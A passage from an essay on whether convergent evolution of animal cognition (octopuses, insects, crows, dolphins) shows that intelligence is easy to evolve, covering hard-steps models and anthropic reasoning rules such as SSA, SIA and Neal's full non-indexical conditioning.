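Extensibility could also be a common by-product of something small animals need anyway, such as a nervous system that keeps working as they grow. Jokura and Jékely report that the meshes of a comb jelly's nerve net keep the same size and shape in animals of different sizes, so the net must expand by adding more meshes. This is much simpler than evolving a cortex, but it suggests that designs that tolerate additions need not be unusual.

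Comb jellies may have evolved neurons separately and have never evolved a complex brain, but this is only weak evidence that our ancestor's design alone was extensible. If every lineage had a 10 per cent chance of evolving a complex brain, a single lineage would still fail nine times out of ten. Comb jellies also live in a way that may give them little use for a complex brain.

### Designs that block better ones

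Shulman and Bostrom described a more troubling version in a footnote. In it, nervous systems evolve quickly on almost every planet with animals, but very few designs are extensible. Whichever design comes first spreads into all the ways of life in which neurons are useful and leaves no room for a better one to evolve, so most planets keep a poor design.

The hard-steps model can't detect such dead ends. Let g be the chance that the first design is a good one. If observers also need n ordinary hard steps, their chance of evolving by time T is roughly:

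P(observers by time T) ≈ g × P(all n steps by time T)

The factor g does not depend on time, because each planet gets only one draw and waiting does not improve a bad one. On planets where observers evolve, the draw went well, so g cancels out and the timetable is the same whether g is one half or one in a trillion. If poor designs did not block better ones, there would be repeated chances to evolve a good one. Evolving a good design would then be an ordinary hard step, and would count towards the limit that the remaining time sets on the number of such steps.

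Repeated evolution doesn't reveal dead-end designs either, because every lineage that later evolved a complex brain inherited the good design. If comb jellies evolved their neurons separately, then at least two kinds of nervous system have coexisted on Earth for more than 500 million years, and the first did not prevent the second. This would be some evidence against complete blocking, but it would not rule out a weaker version, in which later nervous systems survive in marginal niches but never take over the ways of life that reward a large brain.

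The hypothesis requires both that good designs are rare and that early designs are hard to displace. Nobody has direct evidence for the first. The second is easier to believe, since established competitors often hold back newcomers, but it would have to be true across a whole planet for hundreds of millions of years.

### Did observers need the side branches?

All animals on Earth also share their surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom mentioned the laws of physics, the layout of the Solar System and Earth's geology, any of which might be unusually favourable to intelligence. Repeated evolution on one planet cannot test this, because every lineage had the same advantages, including any luck involved in the late rise in oxygen.

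Other species are part of those surroundings. As Mills and colleagues note, Barrow and Tipler stressed that a hard step could occur outside the human lineage. The photosynthesis that filled the air with oxygen evolved in bacteria that were not our ancestors. Some researchers also consider the colonisation of land by plants, animals and fungi a candidate hard step.

Insects might have been necessary in a similar way. They pollinate most flowering plants, and the anthropologist Robert Sussman argued that early primates evolved while feeding on the fruit and flowers of such plants. If he was right, and if the plants depended on insects that could learn which flowers to visit, observers like us needed insect cognition even though we didn't descend from insects.

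Each link in this chain is open to doubt. Matt Cartmill, another anthropologist, explained the grasping hands and forward-facing eyes of primates as adaptations for catching insects, and insects don't have to be clever to be prey. Beetles and flies pollinate flowers without showing all the abilities of bees. Observers on other planets need not resemble primates.

But even a small chance that observers needed insects limits how strong the evidence from insects can be. The two earlier hypotheses were that insect-level cognition evolves outside the ancestral line on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of suitable planets. If observers certainly did not need it there, finding it favours the second hypothesis by 100 to 1. With a 1 per cent chance that they did need it, the ratio falls to about 50 to 1, and with a 10 per cent chance to about 9 to 1. Octopuses are safer evidence in this respect, since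 nobody has suggested a plausible way for primates to have depended on them.

### What repeated evolution still rules out

Despite these doubts, Shulman and Bostrom thought that repeated evolution is evidence that getting from the first simple nervous systems to fairly complex brains was not extremely difficult. In his slides, Shulman said that reaching the level of an octopus required no hard step much after the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago.

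In the invented figures for complex brains, 2 lineages out of 20 succeeded. The best estimate of each lineage's chance is then 10 per cent, which gives an 88 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If the same 2 successes came from 200 candidates, the best estimate falls to 1 per cent each, but the chance of at least one success is still 87 per cent. In both cases, at least one lineage will probably evolve a complex brain on a planet with an ancestor and surroundings like ours.

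Suppose observers evolve on only one suitable planet in a trillion. The evolution of complex brains from the worm can account for almost none of that improbability. The rest must come from what happened before the worm, the worm itself, conditions that all of Earth's animals shared, or the later evolution of human intelligence.

This removes much of what people find impressive about the history of brains, including the growth from a worm's few neurons to the 500 million of an octopus. Any extraordinary luck in the part of the history that animals share has to lie in something a tiny worm could already possess, such as a type of cell, a set of genes or a way of connecting neurons. Observers would find a lucky worm in their past as surely as an ordinary one, so we can't dismiss this possibility by saying that lucky worms are rare. We can only ask how likely it is that complex brains require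 some inherited feature that is hard to evolve, and biologists have not yet identified one. The evidence from insects and octopuses therefore supports only the claim that their level of cognition is not extremely hard to evolve, given an animal with a nervous system like the worm's and a planet like Earth.

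## Does the argument extend to crows, apes and humans?

Crows, elephants and dolphins come much closer than insects to human intelligence, and because none is our ancestor, their abilities can be evidence in the same way as an octopus's. But they are more closely related to us than octopuses or insects are, so they inherited more of whatever made human intelligence possible. Only our lineage is known to have gone further, and we were bound to find that it had, since we belong to it. To judge how hard the last stage was, we therefore have to rely on dates, on animals that did not reach human intelligence, and on what biologists know about how brains grow.

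### What crows, elephants and dolphins can do

In the most famous experiment on crows, a New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to pull a small bucket of food up a vertical tube. Shulman and Bostrom point out that nobody had trained her to do this. Crows in the wild make tools from sticks and leaves to hunt insects, and they deceive other crows to protect hidden food. Biologists later saw wild-caught New Caledonian crows bend plant stems while making tools, so Betty may have adapted a habit of her species instead of inventing the hook herself. Even so, toolmaking evolved in a lineage that split from ours about 300 million years ago.

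For elephants, Shulman and Bostrom relied on a review in which Richard Byrne, Lucy Bates and Cynthia Moss argued that elephants are comparable to the non-human great apes, because they use tools, have some sense of number, seem to show empathy and can pass the mirror test. The evidence that elephants pass the mirror test is thin. In the best-known experiment, one elephant out of three touched a mark on her head that she could see only in the mirror.

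Some wild bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia, carry sponges on their snouts while they search the sea floor for fish. The sponge probably protects the snout, and young dolphins seem to learn the technique from their mothers. Each dolphin also has its own whistle and will answer when researchers play back a copy of it.

The biologist Anna Dornhaus argues in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"* that this kind of flexible cognition is common because it is often beneficial. It tends to evolve in animals that eat many kinds of food or have to extract their food from something. It also requires surroundings that change, but not so fast that what an animal learns soon becomes useless. She expects it to be common wherever there is life.

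Dornhaus also warns that one cognitive skill is a poor guide to others. A reed warbler can tell a cuckoo's egg from its own even when they barely differ, yet it will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like its own. Crows, elephants and dolphins are therefore good evidence that tool use and social learning can evolve repeatedly, but weaker evidence that a single general ability has evolved repeatedly.

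### How much did they inherit?

The later an animal's lineage split from ours, the more we both inherited from our common ancestor, and the less we can learn from its success about the earlier stages.

| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | What that ancestor already had | What the animal's abilities are evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus | At least 560 million years ago | A very simple nervous system | Getting from a worm to a complex brain |
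| Crow | About 300 million years ago | A complete vertebrate brain | Getting from an early land vertebrate to toolmaking |
| Elephant, dolphin | About 100 million years ago | A mammal's brain, including a cortex | Getting from a small mammal to a large, flexible brain |
| Chimpanzee | About 6 million years ago | An ape's brain | Very little, since we inherited most of the same abilities |

Chimpanzees are the least useful animals in the table for this purpose, although by most accounts they are the cleverest. They probably inherited most of their abilities from apes that were also our ancestors, and we were therefore bound to find those apes in our past.

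Crows are more useful to the argument if their higher abilities evolved separately from ours. Mammals process much of what they see and hear in a layered cortex, while the matching parts of a bird's brain are largely clusters of cells. Anatomists have argued for over a century about whether the two structures are versions of one inherited structure.

Two studies published in *Science* in February 2025 suggest that both sides were partly right. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues compared the developing brains of chicks, mice and geckos. They found that neurons in comparable sensory circuits formed at different times and in different brain regions across the species, and concluded that birds and mammals had evolved similar circuits independently. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues compared cell types. They found that chickens share most types of inhibitory neuron, which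 damp down activity, with mice and reptiles, but that many of their excitatory neurons have diverged.

Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved their brain circuits separately, but from a partly shared set of cell types. If evolving those cell types took unusual luck, we couldn't tell from crows, because they inherited them too. Octopuses are more useful evidence because they became flexible learners without inheriting a vertebrate brain.

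### Did one asteroid give them all their chance?

Mammals and birds flourished after an asteroid struck Earth 66 million years ago and killed all dinosaurs except birds. According to some older estimates, brains hardly grew relative to bodies during the age of the dinosaurs, and began to do so only after the impact. Perhaps the dinosaurs had been holding other animals back. The evolution of intelligence would then have required an impact severe enough to remove them, but mild enough to spare the ancestors of crows, elephants and humans. Ravens and elephants would exist because of the same impact as humans, so they could not show that intelligence evolves easily without such a disaster.

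If observers needed the impact, the successes that followed it are evidence only about planets that have had a similar impact. But the luck involved is modest. If asteroids of this size arrive every 200 million years on average, and one in ten does the right amount of damage, the chance of a suitable impact in any billion years is about 40 per cent. Needing such an impact could make observers two or three times rarer, but not a trillion times rarer.

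The link between the impact and larger brains is also loose. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues reported in 2022 that mammals' bodies grew faster than their brains for roughly the first 10 million years after the impact, so their brains became smaller in proportion. The impact seems to have mattered less for octopuses, since some octopus fossils are over 90 million years old. But it killed many sea animals too, and we can't tell from fossils how clever the early octopuses were.

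### Why is there only one human-level species?

Neanderthals came close to human-level intelligence or perhaps reached it, but they shared nearly all of their ancestry with us, so they hardly count as a second origin.

Dornhaus shows that the estimated success rate for evolving human-like intelligence depends heavily on what we count as an attempt. The rate is 100% if Earth had only one attempt, but about 1 in 10 million if each of its species had one. She prefers the smaller figure but accepts that we can't estimate it even to the nearest power of ten, and that only sufficiently distinct lineages should count as separate attempts. I would restrict the count further, since most of those species are insects and had no realistic chance of evolving human-like intelligence.

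She also argues that human-like intelligence must be improbable because it was missing for over 99.99 per cent of Earth's history. Lineweaver reasoned in much the same way in Inference. If Earth's history were an experiment lasting 40 minutes, human-like intelligence would have appeared about a second ago. But observers who ask how probable their intelligence was soon after they evolve will always find that it is recent, whether it was easy or hard to evolve. The short time since humans appeared is therefore not evidence either way. The useful figures are how long suitable animals had existed before humans appeared and how much time evolution still had.

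Our uniqueness is weak evidence that human-level intelligence is hard to evolve, for a similar reason. Suppose a new lineage reaches human-level intelligence every 10 million years on average, once a planet has animals like crows and apes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. The chance that a second lineage would have appeared in that time is only about 3 per cent, so 97 per cent of observers at our stage would be alone. If human-level intelligence were almost impossible to evolve, nearly 100 per cent would be. Our uniqueness is therefore only about 1.03 times as likely under extreme difficulty as under the 10-million-year rate.

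Waiting longer might not produce a second such species, because the first may prevent it. Shulman and Bostrom note that humans have caused mass extinctions, including those of all the other hominids in their account, and are now firmly established as the dominant tool-user. If other intelligent species usually do the same, most civilisations will have no neighbours of comparable intelligence, even where such neighbours could easily have evolved. An earlier species could also have prevented us from evolving, and its members would then be the ones without intelligent neighbours.

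This effect would be weaker if most intelligent animals could not manipulate objects well enough to develop technology. Intelligent whales, for example, might not stop another intelligent species from evolving on land. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that most intelligent lineages on Earth can use tools, with whales and dolphins as the possible exception.

### How recent could the last hard step be?

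If n hard steps fall at random in a habitable period T, the chance that a given step follows the one before it within a time g is:

P(gap shorter than g) = 1 − (1 − g/T)ⁿ

Our last common ancestor with chimpanzees lived roughly 6 million years ago. With Watson's estimate of four hard steps and a T of 5.5 billion years, the chance that two successive hard steps fall within 6 million years of each other is about 0.4 per cent. The chance that they fall within 500 million years of each other, roughly the time since early fish, is about 32 per cent.

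The figure of 0.4 per cent counts strongly against two hard steps between apes and humans. Shulman and Bostrom used the model this way to conclude that at most one hard step occurred in those 6 million years.

A single hard step between apes and humans is harder to rule out. If human intelligence was the last hard step, it would look recent to any observers who arrived soon afterwards. The case against such a step depends on how long animals capable of taking it had already existed. The step happened very quickly if only an ape like our ancestor 6 million years ago could take it, but it took much longer if the first mammals with large brains could have taken it too.

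The table below shows how the result changes with the starting point, again assuming four hard steps. The last column uses the earlier formula for a quick start and gives the most the date could favour an easy step over a hard one.

| First animal that could have taken the step | Time before humans (million years) | Chance that a hard step would come this soon | Greatest support for an easy step |
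|---|---|---|---|
| Last common ancestor with chimpanzees | 6 | 0.4% | 84 to 1 |
| Early great apes | 15 | 1% | 34 to 1 |
| Last common ancestor with dolphins | 100 | 7% | 5 to 1 |
| Last common ancestor with crows | 300 | 20% | 1.7 to 1 |
| Early fish | 500 | 32% | 1 to 1 |

The dates are therefore evidence against a hard step that became possible only in the last few million years, but they are easily compatible with one that could have happened at any time since early fish. We don't know which of these starting points is right. The date of six million years ago marks when our ancestors split from those of our closest surviving relatives, chimpanzees and bonobos, but ape-level cognition may be much older. If those two species had died out, we would probably be counting from our split with gorillas instead.

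The calculation assumes, as the model does, that the hard steps happened in a fixed order, that their chances of happening stayed constant over time, and that nothing could undo them. If catastrophes can undo them, as in Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's extension of the model, short waits are less surprising. The chance of success may also have risen as large-brained species became more numerous.

The number of hard steps matters less. With seven steps, the chances for 6 million and 500 million years rise to about 0.8 and 49 per cent respectively. A more serious worry is that Earth might stop being suitable for large animals long before it becomes uninhabitable. Shulman and Bostrom accept this possibility and treat a billion more years as an upper limit. If large mammals had only 200 million years in total, a wait of 100 million years would not be surprising.

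### The "pretty smart" species

In an online debate about what to infer from clever animals that never became human-like, one participant suspected that getting from dolphin-level to human-level intelligence is hard, and that for every species that manages it, many become "pretty smart" and then get stuck. Candidates for the stuck species included dolphins, whales, elephants, seals, crows, parrots, octopuses, tigers, some dogs and some of the large mammals of the last ice age. The participant could imagine several more lineages reaching the level of dolphins if evolution carried on, but had difficulty imagining any of them developing a culture that builds on itself.

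The other participant replied that humans had arrived suspiciously early. Our last common ancestor with dolphins lived about 100 million years ago, and life on Earth probably has more than a billion years left. If the last stage required great luck, it could have happened at almost any time in those 1.1 billion years, so the chance of it happening in any particular million years is about 1 in 1,000. If it required only steady progress lasting somewhere between 1 and 100 million years, the chance is 1 in 100. The date would therefore favour an easy last stage by about 10 to 1. Allowing a 20 per cent chance that evolution had only 200 million years to succeed reduces the ratio to about 4.5 to 1.

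Even the lower figure may be too high. In this comparison, the hard route also needs a period of steady progress before it can succeed by luck. If the lucky success could have come at any time in the 1.1 billion years, and steady progress might have taken up to 500 million years, the ratio is only about 2 to 1.

The second participant then restated the argument by counting lineages. If humans came from about the third lineage to become pretty smart, and Earth had time for 30, we succeeded in the first tenth of the attempts. If we use a looser definition of "pretty smart", there may have been 30 such lineages so far, but we should then expect about 300 in total, so humans would still have come in the first tenth.

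Both participants are partly right, and a simple model shows why. Suppose that each pretty smart lineage has a chance q of reaching human level, and that there is time for M of them. On planets where one of them succeeds, the chance that the first success is the kth lineage is:

q × (1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − q)ᴹ)

The table shows the results if humans were the tenth lineage and there was time for 100.

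| Chance of success per lineage | Probability that the tenth succeeds first | Support compared with a chance near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.4% | 1.4 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.9% | 3.9 |
| 3 in 10 | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

The nine stalled lineages are good evidence that success is not close to automatic, but poor evidence that it is close to impossible. If it were, we would expect to see more stalled lineages. The best estimate of the chance of success is 1 in 10, and the evidence favours that estimate over near impossibility by about 4 to 1. Someone who began 90 per cent confident that the last stage is nearly impossible, and thought 1 in 10 the only alternative, should still be about 70 per cent confident after seeing this evidence.

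The model is only as reliable as its list of lineages. People decide which animals count as pretty smart after seeing how clever the smartest nonhuman animals turned out to be, and they have to guess how many more lineages would have followed. Elephants and crows are also still evolving, so we can't be sure that they won't become more intelligent.

### Could evolution scale up an animal mind?

The last stage would look much easier if the human brain were mainly a larger version of an ape's. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Shulman whether clever octopuses and mammals that fell short of human intelligence were evidence of a hard step. Shulman thought this was a reasonable place to look for one, but did not find the evidence particularly compelling.

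He pointed to the work of the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who finds out how many neurons a brain has by dissolving it and counting the cell nuclei. She has described the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. It is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and humans have a longer childhood in which to train it. Scientific American's *Animal Intelligence and the Evolution of the Human Mind* similarly likens human intelligence to an upgrade of what other primates have, with more neurons in the cortex and thicker insulation around nerves, which speeds up their signals.

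If enlarging a brain is so effective, we need to know why other animals did not do it. According to a letter in Inference, brain tissue uses more than 20 times as much energy as the same amount of muscle, and most animals have the smallest brain that lets them feed, escape and find mates.

A long childhood is an even greater disadvantage for an animal that is likely to die young. Shulman gave the example of a small mammal or lizard with a 50 per cent chance of dying every few months. If that means every three months, only about 1 in 1,000 would survive a childhood of 30 months, so there is almost no benefit in learning for that long. Whales live longer and have very large brains, but they have no hands, which limits what they can do with what they learn.

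In Shulman's account, culture set humans apart from other primates. Other primates discover techniques and copy one another, but they don't actively teach, and a group can easily lose what one member discovered. Even humans can lose skills when there are too few of them, as Tasmania's small population lost some of its fishing techniques after it became isolated. Once our ancestors were gaining knowledge faster than they lost it, a better brain had more to learn and could bring a net advantage. A small biological change could then have had enormous results, and the gap between humans and other animals would make that change look larger than it was.

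This is plausible, but brain size alone can't explain it. By one count, an orca has about twice as many neurons in its neocortex as a human. Shulman put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability among people at only 0.25 to 0.3, so he estimated that doubling the human brain would raise ability by about two standard deviations, roughly the distance from an average person to the top 2 or 3 per cent. Tripling an ape's brain would have to do much more than that to produce human intelligence, unless culture multiplied the effect or the brain's wiring also changed.

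Birds show that several kinds of brain can hold many neurons. *Neurons And Intelligence* gives figures of about 7,000 neurons per milligram of brain for elephants, 25,000 for humans and up to 200,000 for birds, so a small crow can have as many neurons as a fairly large monkey. Birds evolved this density because they have to stay light enough to fly, and the same limit has kept their brains small. Nobody knows what a crow's brain would do at a hundred times its present size. It might support language, or it might only make crows better at what they already do.

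Dornhaus doubts that ordinary advantages can explain the human brain. Many large mammals live on the African savannah and many primates live in groups, but none of the others became anything like us. Early humans also didn't become more numerous as their brains grew. She thinks our intelligence is most plausibly an accident of sexual selection, in which a trait such as the peacock's tail grows because mates prefer it.

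If she is right, human-like intelligence is rare because animals seldom have a reason to evolve it, and it may not require a rare design. Sexual selection is very common and has exaggerated many different traits. If it exaggerated intelligence in one clever lineage out of a thousand, human-like minds would be very unusual among species, but a planet with enough clever lineages would still have a fair chance of producing them.

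## Does the answer depend on how one reasons about one's own existence?

Most of the calculations so far have treated Earth as a random draw from the planets that have observers. They follow the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), the rule that one should reason as if drawn at random from all actual observers in one's reference class, which might be all humans or all intelligent beings. The main rival is the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), the rule that one's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. People who accept SIA usually combine it with SSA, and "SIA" here means the two together. The choice between SSA and SIA hardly affects the evidence from octopuses, but it greatly affects the evidence from early fish and from humans.

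### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom explain the two rules with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10; if tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into another room or communicate with anyone else. Everyone knows how the experiment works, and you find that your room number is 10 or lower. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

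Under SSA, you should have thought heads and tails equally likely before you learned your room number, because everyone God creates will find that they exist, whichever way the coin lands. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if it landed heads, but had only a 1 in 100 chance of this if it landed tails. Your confidence in heads should therefore rise to 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

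Under SIA, your existence is evidence for tails, because tails produces 100 times as many people. Before you learned your room number, you should therefore have thought tails 100 times as likely as heads. The room number then favours heads by 100 to 1. The two shifts cancel out, so your confidence in heads should be one half.

Shulman's slides make SIA seem natural by comparing existence to a telephone call. A radio show tosses a coin, then calls one number from the directory if the coin lands heads and 100 numbers if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should suspect tails. A defender of SSA can reply that telephone subscribers exist whether or not anyone calls them, while observers do not exist before they are created.

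### What each rule does to the waypoints

If the reference class contains only humans and beings of similar intelligence, SSA leads to the same conclusions as the earlier sections. The mere fact that human intelligence and its prerequisites evolved is not evidence of how easily they evolve, so the useful evidence comes from traits that observers did not require and from traits that evolved more than once.

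Under SIA, the evolution of human intelligence is strong evidence for Non-hard Intelligence. Non-hard Intelligence would produce about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us as Hard Intelligence, so our existence favours it by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1. A probe that found a civilisation on a randomly chosen planet would give nearly the same ratio. SIA therefore makes premise 1 of the waypoint argument false, because the evidence from fish can't be less biased than the evidence from humans if the latter isn't biased at all.

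SIA also favours the hypothesis that fish-level cognition evolves easily. Suppose it evolves on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of suitable planets, and that the later stages are equally difficult in both cases. The second hypothesis implies 100 times as many observers, so under SIA our existence favours it by 100 to 1. As before, if observers can evolve only after fish-level cognition, the fossils add no further evidence.

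Octopuses and other examples of convergent evolution still count as evidence under SIA, but they have little effect on the conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence. Even then, someone who accepts SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false. Shulman's slides call this "almost an a priori argument", since the conclusion barely depends on what biologists discover.

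### What SIA costs

Many people find it hard to believe that we can learn so much about evolution without studying it. Nick Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA concerns a presumptuous philosopher. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006) gives a version in which she compares two otherwise equally plausible theories, one implying that the universe contains about ten trillion intelligent species and the other that it contains about ten. SIA makes her a trillion times more confident in the first theory. She will reject almost any experimental result that contradicts it, because the chance of fraud or error is greater than one in a trillion.

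Shulman and Bostrom mention a more extreme consequence. Anyone who gives any positive probability to the world containing infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it does after applying SIA. They acknowledge that a defender of SIA may accept this.

Rejecting SIA also has a drawback. You are roughly the 60 billionth human to be born. Under SSA with humans as the reference class, being born this early is much more probable if only a few hundred billion humans will ever live than if hundreds of trillions will. This is the doomsday argument, which raises the probability that humanity will end early without using any evidence about wars or asteroids. SIA cancels this effect, just as it cancels the effect of the room number. Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument and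 even stranger conclusions.

### Late arrival, an empty sky and simulations

SIA favours hypotheses on which more observers have evidence matching ours, so it doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence. Our evidence includes the fact that intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on our planet. If it usually appeared much sooner, more planets would have observers, but fewer would have observers who arrived this late.

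A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that intelligence requires a single random step with an expected waiting time β. The frequency of planets where it first appears at about time t is proportional to:

e^(−t/β) / β

The number of observers in our position is highest when the expected wait for intelligence, β, equals the time it took on Earth, t, which is about 4.5 billion years. An expected wait of 45 billion years would give about a quarter as many such observers, and one of 450 million years only about 1/800 as many. The late arrival of humans is therefore strong evidence against intelligence evolving very easily, even under SIA. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that SIA might favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence evolves fairly reliably on planets with life but typically takes several billion years.

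The lack of any visible alien civilisation is another complication. If civilisations were common and could cross space, one might have colonised Earth before humans evolved, or at least have become visible to us. SIA favours explanations that allow for many observers like us, such as that interstellar travel is practically impossible or that civilisations nearly always destroy themselves before they can colonise space. Under SIA, someone who began with only 0.1 per cent confidence in such explanations should come to strongly prefer them to the explanation that intelligence is extremely rare.

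SIA may also undermine the assumption that the sky we see is real. If computer simulations of brains can be conscious, advanced civilisations might create vastly more simulated observers with our experiences than evolution did. SIA turns a small suspicion that we are simulated into near certainty. The number of observers would then depend mainly on how much of the material in the universe civilisations used for computing. Once intelligence was common enough for civilisations to claim most of that material, making intelligence more common would add few observers. Shulman and Bostrom therefore allowed that intelligence could arise orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system. SIA would still rule out Hard Intelligence, because civilisations would then leave almost all the material unclaimed.

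### Were there observers before humans?

The waypoint argument assumes that observers came long after fish and insects. That is true if an observer must be able to ask how it came to exist. But if anything with experiences counts as an observer, and fish have experiences, there were observers as soon as there were fish.

Suppose that fish evolve on 100 planets, and that humans later evolve on either 50 of those planets or only one. Under SSA with only humans in the reference class, finding yourself human doesn't favour either hypothesis. If the class also includes fish, and each planet has far more fish than humans, then nearly all members are fish under both hypotheses, but the proportion who are human is about 50 times higher under the first. Finding yourself human therefore favours the first hypothesis by about 50 to 1.

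This result is evidence of how often humans follow fish, but not of how hard fish were to evolve. Suppose instead that humans evolve on half of all planets with fish, and that there are either 100 such planets or ten. The proportion of humans in the class is the same in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1. With fish in the class, every observer lives on a planet where at least fish-level cognition evolved. The observer selection effect now keeps us from inferring how hard fish were to evolve, and human intelligence becomes the better evidence, which is the reverse of the waypoint argument's conclusion.

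Widening the class further to include worms would move the problem further back. If worms exist on 1,000 planets, the proportion of humans in the class is ten times higher if fish evolve on 100 of those planets than if they evolve on ten. Being human would then be evidence that fish evolve easily from worms, but not that worms evolve easily. Under SSA, we can never infer from our own existence how hard it is for the simplest members of the class to evolve.

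### Do animals belong in the reference class?

The best reason to include animals in the reference class is that excluding them can look arbitrary. Pruss (2017), in *An argument that insects are not conscious*, asks whether restricting the class to intelligent observers would be ad hoc and, if we allow that restriction, why we should not restrict the class further. The choice of class matters even in God's Coin Toss, where SSA leaves the probability of heads at one half if the class contains only people who have discovered that they are in one of the first ten rooms.

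But a wide reference class has consequences that are hard to accept. There are about a billion insects for every human, by the figures Shulman and Bostrom use. If insects are conscious, and SSA applies to all conscious beings, you had about a one in a billion chance of being human instead of an insect. Your being human would then be overwhelming evidence that insects are not conscious. Pruss set out this argument but doubted it was a good one. Standish (2008) calls the simplest version naive in *Ants are not Conscious*, and notes that one might limit the class to beings that can introspect or understand such arguments.

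The insect argument also threatens the 50 to 1 ratio from the fish example. Suppose each planet has a million fish for every human, and someone is 99 per cent confident that fish are conscious. Under SSA with all conscious beings in the reference class, she would be very unlikely to find herself human if fish were conscious, so she should become almost certain that they are not. If they are not, the class contains only humans, and the ratio falls back to almost exactly 1. A class this wide therefore helps only people who are practically certain that fish are conscious.

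One response is to give some minds more weight than others, though nobody knows how to measure these weights. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) proposes treating oneself as a random point in all consciousness, so that one is more likely to be a mind with more of it. Being human would then be unsurprising if a human had about a billion times as much consciousness as an insect. Weighting also changes the ratio in the fish example, to about 34 to 1 if all the fish on a planet together counted for as much as its humans, and to about 2 to 1 if they counted for a hundredth as much.

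Carter preferred a middle course. In *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, he included all observers "sufficiently comparable with ourselves", which covers extraterrestrials with similar intellectual abilities but presumably not fish. In *Micro-Anthropic Principle for Quantum theory*, he argued against a class containing only oneself, because comparable observers deserve to be treated alike. This is sensible, but "sufficiently comparable" leaves the boundary vague. Neal thinks choosing a reference class at all is misguided. A reference class isn't a belief about the world, so he finds it unreasonable that choosing one should change our beliefs about facts.

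SIA avoids most of this dispute. Adding fish to the class makes a hypothesis with many fish more probable, since it implies more observers, but it also makes being human less probable under that hypothesis by the same factor. The two effects cancel, so only the number of observers in our situation matters.

### Conditioning on everything one knows

Neal proposed dropping both SSA and SIA. In his method, full non-indexical conditioning, you ask how probable it is under each hypothesis that someone somewhere has exactly your memories. You don't treat yourself as a random draw, so you need no reference class. Fish matter only if they affect the chance that a person with your memories exists.

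The chance that someone with your memories exists is tiny on any one planet, so it grows almost in proportion to the number of planets where humans evolve. If there are 50 such planets instead of one, the chance is about 50 times as high. Neal's method therefore usually agrees with SIA. The table gives the likelihood ratios in favour of the first hypothesis in each pair, assuming that fish vastly outnumber humans and are certainly conscious.

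| Approach | Humans on 50 of 100 fish planets, or on 1 | Fish on 100 planets or on 10, with humans on half | Echolocation on 100% or 1% of planets with observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, humans only | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| SSA, humans and fish | 50 | 1 | 100 |
| SIA | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Neal's method | 50 | 10 | 100 |

All four approaches agree about any waypoint that observers did not need, such as echolocation, so this part of the evidence doesn't depend on which approach is right.

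Neal supports his method by imagining companions, such as intelligent beings that live in the atmosphere of every star. They would exist whether or not planets produced humans, so discovering us would give them evidence that intelligence evolves easily, just as it would for the probe. If we shared all our evidence with them, we and they should reach the same conclusion. Under SSA, the two groups would disagree if each included only its own kind in its reference class. Putting everyone in one class restores agreement, but the answer then depends on how numerous the star-beings are, which seems irrelevant to how easily intelligence evolves on planets.

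The companions also help Neal answer the presumptuous philosopher objection. He thinks the philosopher's preference can be reasonable when two theories differ in how densely observers are spread through the same universe, as Hard and Non-hard Intelligence do. When the theories differ in the size of the universe, he finds no clear answer.

He also showed that the empty sky limits how common his method can make intelligence. Let p be the chance that someone with your memories arises if no other species interferes, and let m be the expected number of species that would have interfered. The chance that you exist is then about:

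p × e^(−m)

Anything that makes intelligence easier to evolve raises both p and m. If they rise in proportion, your existence is most probable when m is 1. Neal's method therefore favours intelligence being easier to evolve only up to the point where we should expect about one other species to have prevented us from existing or made itself known.

The method breaks down if the universe is infinite. Someone with your memories would then exist somewhere under almost any hypothesis, so you would learn nothing about fish, octopuses or anything else by conditioning on that fact. Neal calculated that such duplicates become likely only in a universe about 10^(30 billion) times as large as the observable universe, and he recommended ignoring infinity for now. That leaves a considerable gap, because many cosmologists take an infinite universe seriously.

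The online post *Anthropics* describes a second problem with duplicates. Suppose there is either one copy of you or 100 identical copies, with equal probability. Someone with your memories exists in both cases, so Neal's method leaves the odds even. Each copy then privately draws a number between one and a million. Whatever number you see, someone with your memories is almost 100 times as likely to have seen it if there are 100 copies. You therefore know before the draw that Neal's method will make you confident there are 100 copies, yet it keeps the odds even until you see your number. SIA avoids this inconsistency because it favours the 100 copies from the start.

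## What would an unbiased waypoint tell an engineer?

Suppose insects and octopuses did show that their level of cognition evolves easily, without depending on some unlikely trait of the worm they both descend from. An engineer who wanted to build a machine with a bee's abilities would still have to ask whether people can solve a problem that is easy for natural selection. The evolutionary argument depends on the premise that they can. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that anyone with enough confidence in engineers doesn't need the argument, because she will expect them to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution.

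### Easy to evolve, easy to build?

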